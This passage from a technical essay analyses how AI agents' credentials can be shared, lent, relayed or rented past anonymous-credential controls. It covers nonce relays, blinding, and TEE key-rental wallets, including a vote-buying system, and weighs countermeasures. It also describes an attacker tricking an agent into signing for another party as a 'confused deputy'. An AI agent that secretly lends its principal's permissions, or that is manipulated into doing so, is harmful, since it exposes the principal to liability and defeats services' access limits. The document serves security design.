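How much a shared link secret exposes depends on what the agent does. If a company's agent uses three credentials only to order stationery, proof that they belong together reveals very little. But a personal assistant may have credentials for a pharmacy, a bank, a newspaper and a political party, and one link secret in all of them would be as revealing as the person's own master key. A log of the agent's work could make this worse, because whoever seized the agent would get the credentials, proof that they are connected and a record of how the agent used them.

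The link secret doesn't expose any of this in normal use, since AnonCreds hides it each time. The danger is that a service will demand proof of a link it doesn't need. A person might find it odd if a newspaper asked for their pharmacy credential, but an agent trying to finish a task may provide it unless its wallet has a rule against doing so.

A sensible compromise is to bind together only the credentials that an agent needs for one task. The agent could have one link secret for its wine permission and proof of age, and another for the pharmacy. The wine shop could then prevent pooling, and nobody could use the secrets to connect the wine purchase to the medicine. This wouldn't satisfy Goodell and Aste, who want no provable links at all, but it would limit what anyone could force the agent to prove.

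Adler and colleagues warn that if AI-powered deception overwhelms websites, institutions may turn to identity systems that tie a person's legal identity to a complete record of what they do online. Requiring every agent to carry its principal's permanent identifier could have a similar result.

### Lending without moving a key

All the methods above try to stop or punish the sharing of a secret, but an agent can lend its permission without sharing any secret. With Goodell and Aste's credentials, agent B could place an order and forward the shop's nonce, y, to agent A. A would get the authentication provider to sign the nonce in the usual way, then send the signature to B, which would give it to the shop.

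The shop receives a valid signature on the nonce it sent, made with the provider's key for "up to £20 at this shop". B never receives A's private key or the bank's signature. Goodell and Aste don't discuss this kind of relay, but their protocol allows it because A never has to prove that it's the party talking to the shop.

B could also blind y before sending it to A. The authentication provider would sign the blinded number as usual, and B would unblind the result. A would then have lent its permission but could not recognise the purchase later, even if it saw the shop's records.

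A strict time limit probably wouldn't detect the relay, because an honest agent also has to contact the authentication provider before it answers. B adds one more message in each direction, which may take a fraction of a second.

The same trick works against the other designs. With link secrets or all-or-nothing sharing, B can pass the shop's challenge to A and pass A's proof back. The master secret stays with A, so nobody learns anything they could use to punish A. LinkDID offers proofs that only a chosen verifier can use, which prevents a dishonest shop from forwarding a customer's proof to another shop. But A can choose the shop B is dealing with as the verifier and give the proof to B.

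A shop could require A's key to sign for the connection itself, so that A had to contact the shop directly. B could still tell A what to buy, and A could buy it and pass it on to B. To tell this from A's normal work, the shop would have to know why A was making the purchase, and no signature can prove that.

### Cutting communication

Computer scientists discussed a similar problem long before AI agents. Miller, Yee and Shapiro write about capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and give their holder access to it. They show that systems based on capabilities can stop access from spreading, though many people had believed otherwise. In the systems they defend, Alice can give Bob access to a resource only if she already has a way to reach him, so the designer can stop her from delegating to Bob by making sure that she can't reach him.

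They contrast this with a model in which capabilities are like door keys that anyone can copy and give to anyone else. Their example is SPKI, a certificate system in which a holder can pass a certificate to anyone else. A credential in a file can be copied and shared in much the same way.

They also describe how Alice can give Bob access that she can take back. She sets up a forwarder that passes Bob's messages to the resource, and she keeps a switch that turns it off. Bob can use the resource, but he never gets Alice's own access to it. Miller and colleagues present this as a way to revoke permissions, but it also shows how easily one party can act for another. If Alice can exchange messages with Bob, she can do what he asks and send him the result.

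Many capability systems let two programs exchange ordinary data while preventing them from exchanging capabilities. This would keep Alice from handing over her access but not from lending it, because the nonce and the signature in the shopping example are both ordinary data.

The only complete remedy is therefore to cut off communication. A principal could run the purchasing agent in an environment that can reach only the bank, the authentication provider and the shop. This would make it much harder for a stranger's agent to borrow the permission, though an agent that can read and post product reviews could still use them to exchange messages with others. This restriction also doesn't help a shop that distrusts the operator, who can open the environment at any time.

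### Renting out a key

Ordinary lending requires some trust. B has to rely on A to answer, and A may not know what B will buy. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, show how hardware can remove this obstacle. They built a cryptocurrency wallet that creates a private key inside a trusted execution environment and never reveals it, even to its owner. The wallet decides who may use the key according to a policy:

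Γ(P, m, st) = 1 or 0

P is the person or program asking for a signature, m is the message and st is the current state, which includes the signatures the wallet has already made. The wallet signs if the result is 1 and refuses if it is 0.

Suppose an operator puts the purchasing agent's keys in such a wallet and rents out three purchases on Wednesday. The policy would let agent B use up to three of the keys that day and stop A from using those three during that time. B wouldn't have to trust A, and A could be sure that B wouldn't use a fourth key.

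Austgen and colleagues built a wallet to show that many blockchain systems wrongly assume that each key belongs to one party. The wallet lets people rent out an account that gets trading discounts, sell tokens they have promised not to sell yet, or share "soulbound" tokens, which are supposed to stay with one person forever. They also built a working system for buying votes. The wallet leaves no direct trace on the blockchain, and the owner of an account can't see what the renters do with it. A renter can also sublet its share without the wallet detecting it.

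These rentals depend on the same kind of hardware that protects agents' keys from thieves. If nobody can extract a key, the renter can be sure that the owner hasn't kept a copy, which makes the key well suited to renting.

As a countermeasure, Austgen and colleagues recommend "complete knowledge", an idea from earlier work by Mahimna Kelkar and others. The holder proves that it knows the private key outright and can use it without restriction. This makes renting risky because, for example, someone who buys a vote can't stop the seller from using the key to vote differently.

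Complete knowledge is less useful for a shop. It doesn't stop A from answering a challenge for B, since A can know its key outright and still lend it. It also seems incompatible with requiring keys to stay in hardware, because a shop can't ask for proof both that nobody can extract a key and that the holder knows it. The shop would have to choose whether to guard against copying or renting.

### Binding approval to one action

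Services can limit the harm from lending better than they can prevent lending. For example, a service can ask the agent to sign a description of the exact purchase instead of a random number. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya show how to turn the proof that someone has a credential into a signature on such a description, which the verifier can keep as a receipt.

A similar change would fit Goodell and Aste's protocol, although they don't propose it. The shop could calculate its nonce as

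y = H(order, n)

where n is a fresh random number and the order lists the item, price, shop and delivery address. The shop would send the order and n along with y. Agent A could calculate the hash itself and refuse to continue if the order wasn't what its principal wanted. The authentication provider would still see only [y].

This helps most against lending that the principal doesn't want. An attacker may trick A into signing for B, which makes A a "confused deputy", the security term for a program manipulated into misusing its authority. If A has to see the order and A's rules allow deliveries only to Anna's address, B can't have the goods sent elsewhere. As in Ganesan's design, a program outside the language model should make this check.

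If A wants to help B, it can knowingly approve B's order. The fixed address still makes lending less useful for physical goods, but not for news articles or data, since A can send B a copy of whatever it buys.

### Small permissions and liable lenders

The number of times an agent can use a credential also affects how much it can lend. An agent with unlimited use of a credential for a newspaper's archive could answer challenges for 1,000 other agents and still read as much as before, so the newspaper might sell one subscription instead of 1,001. A daily limit would cap lending as it caps copying, because the lender and its borrowers would have to share the same allowance. Having the credential expire soon after it is issued also limits how long an unwanted loan can last.

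A service can make the lender pay for what the borrower does. Goodell and Aste suggest that a library could take a security deposit and return it when the book comes back. A tool-hire shop could likewise take a £50 deposit when an agent hires a drill, and keep the money if the drill isn't returned, no matter whose agent collected it. This doesn't require a name, but it works only when the shop can check the outcome.

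If the harm is more serious, the shop may need to find the lender, for example by having an authority decrypt the customer's name. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's version, the customer and the shop first agree in writing on when the name may be decrypted, and the customer encrypts the name together with that agreement. The customer can choose different conditions for each transaction or refuse to accept any, although the shop could then refuse the sale. Whoever decrypts the names becomes another control point.

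The investigation would lead to the lender's principal, not to the borrower. If Anna's agent lends its permission to Ben's, Anna gets the bill. That gives her a reason to choose an agent that doesn't lend, but it's hard on her if an attacker tricked her agent into lending. For routine purchases, it would be fair to limit her liability to what the permission was worth.

### Allowing recorded sub-delegation

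Agents often have a good reason to let another agent help. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that designers should judge an access-control system partly by how well it lets people share the rights they need to cooperate, while limiting the spread of rights that would create vulnerabilities. A shop that bans all sharing hinders cooperation, and because it can't detect lending, the ban may not do much to limit the spread of dangerous rights.

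The shop could instead accept child credentials, which record that the purchasing agent has given a second agent part of its permission. The shop can then see which agent is making the purchase, apply a lower limit to the second agent, and cancel that agent's access without stopping the purchasing agent. It can't do any of this if the purchasing agent lends its permission secretly. However, the record also shows that the two agents work together, which reduces privacy somewhat.

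An agent's operator will use this option only if it's at least as convenient as lending. If the shop charges extra for helpers or takes a day to approve them, operators will have a reason to relay signatures instead. If helpers get the same prices and share the original limit, operators gain little by hiding them.

These measures don't help when the rule is about who the user is. A voter can still sell a credential that works only once, and a child can still borrow an adult's proof of age. In those cases, the service has to deal with the person directly, at least when the vote is cast or the age is checked.
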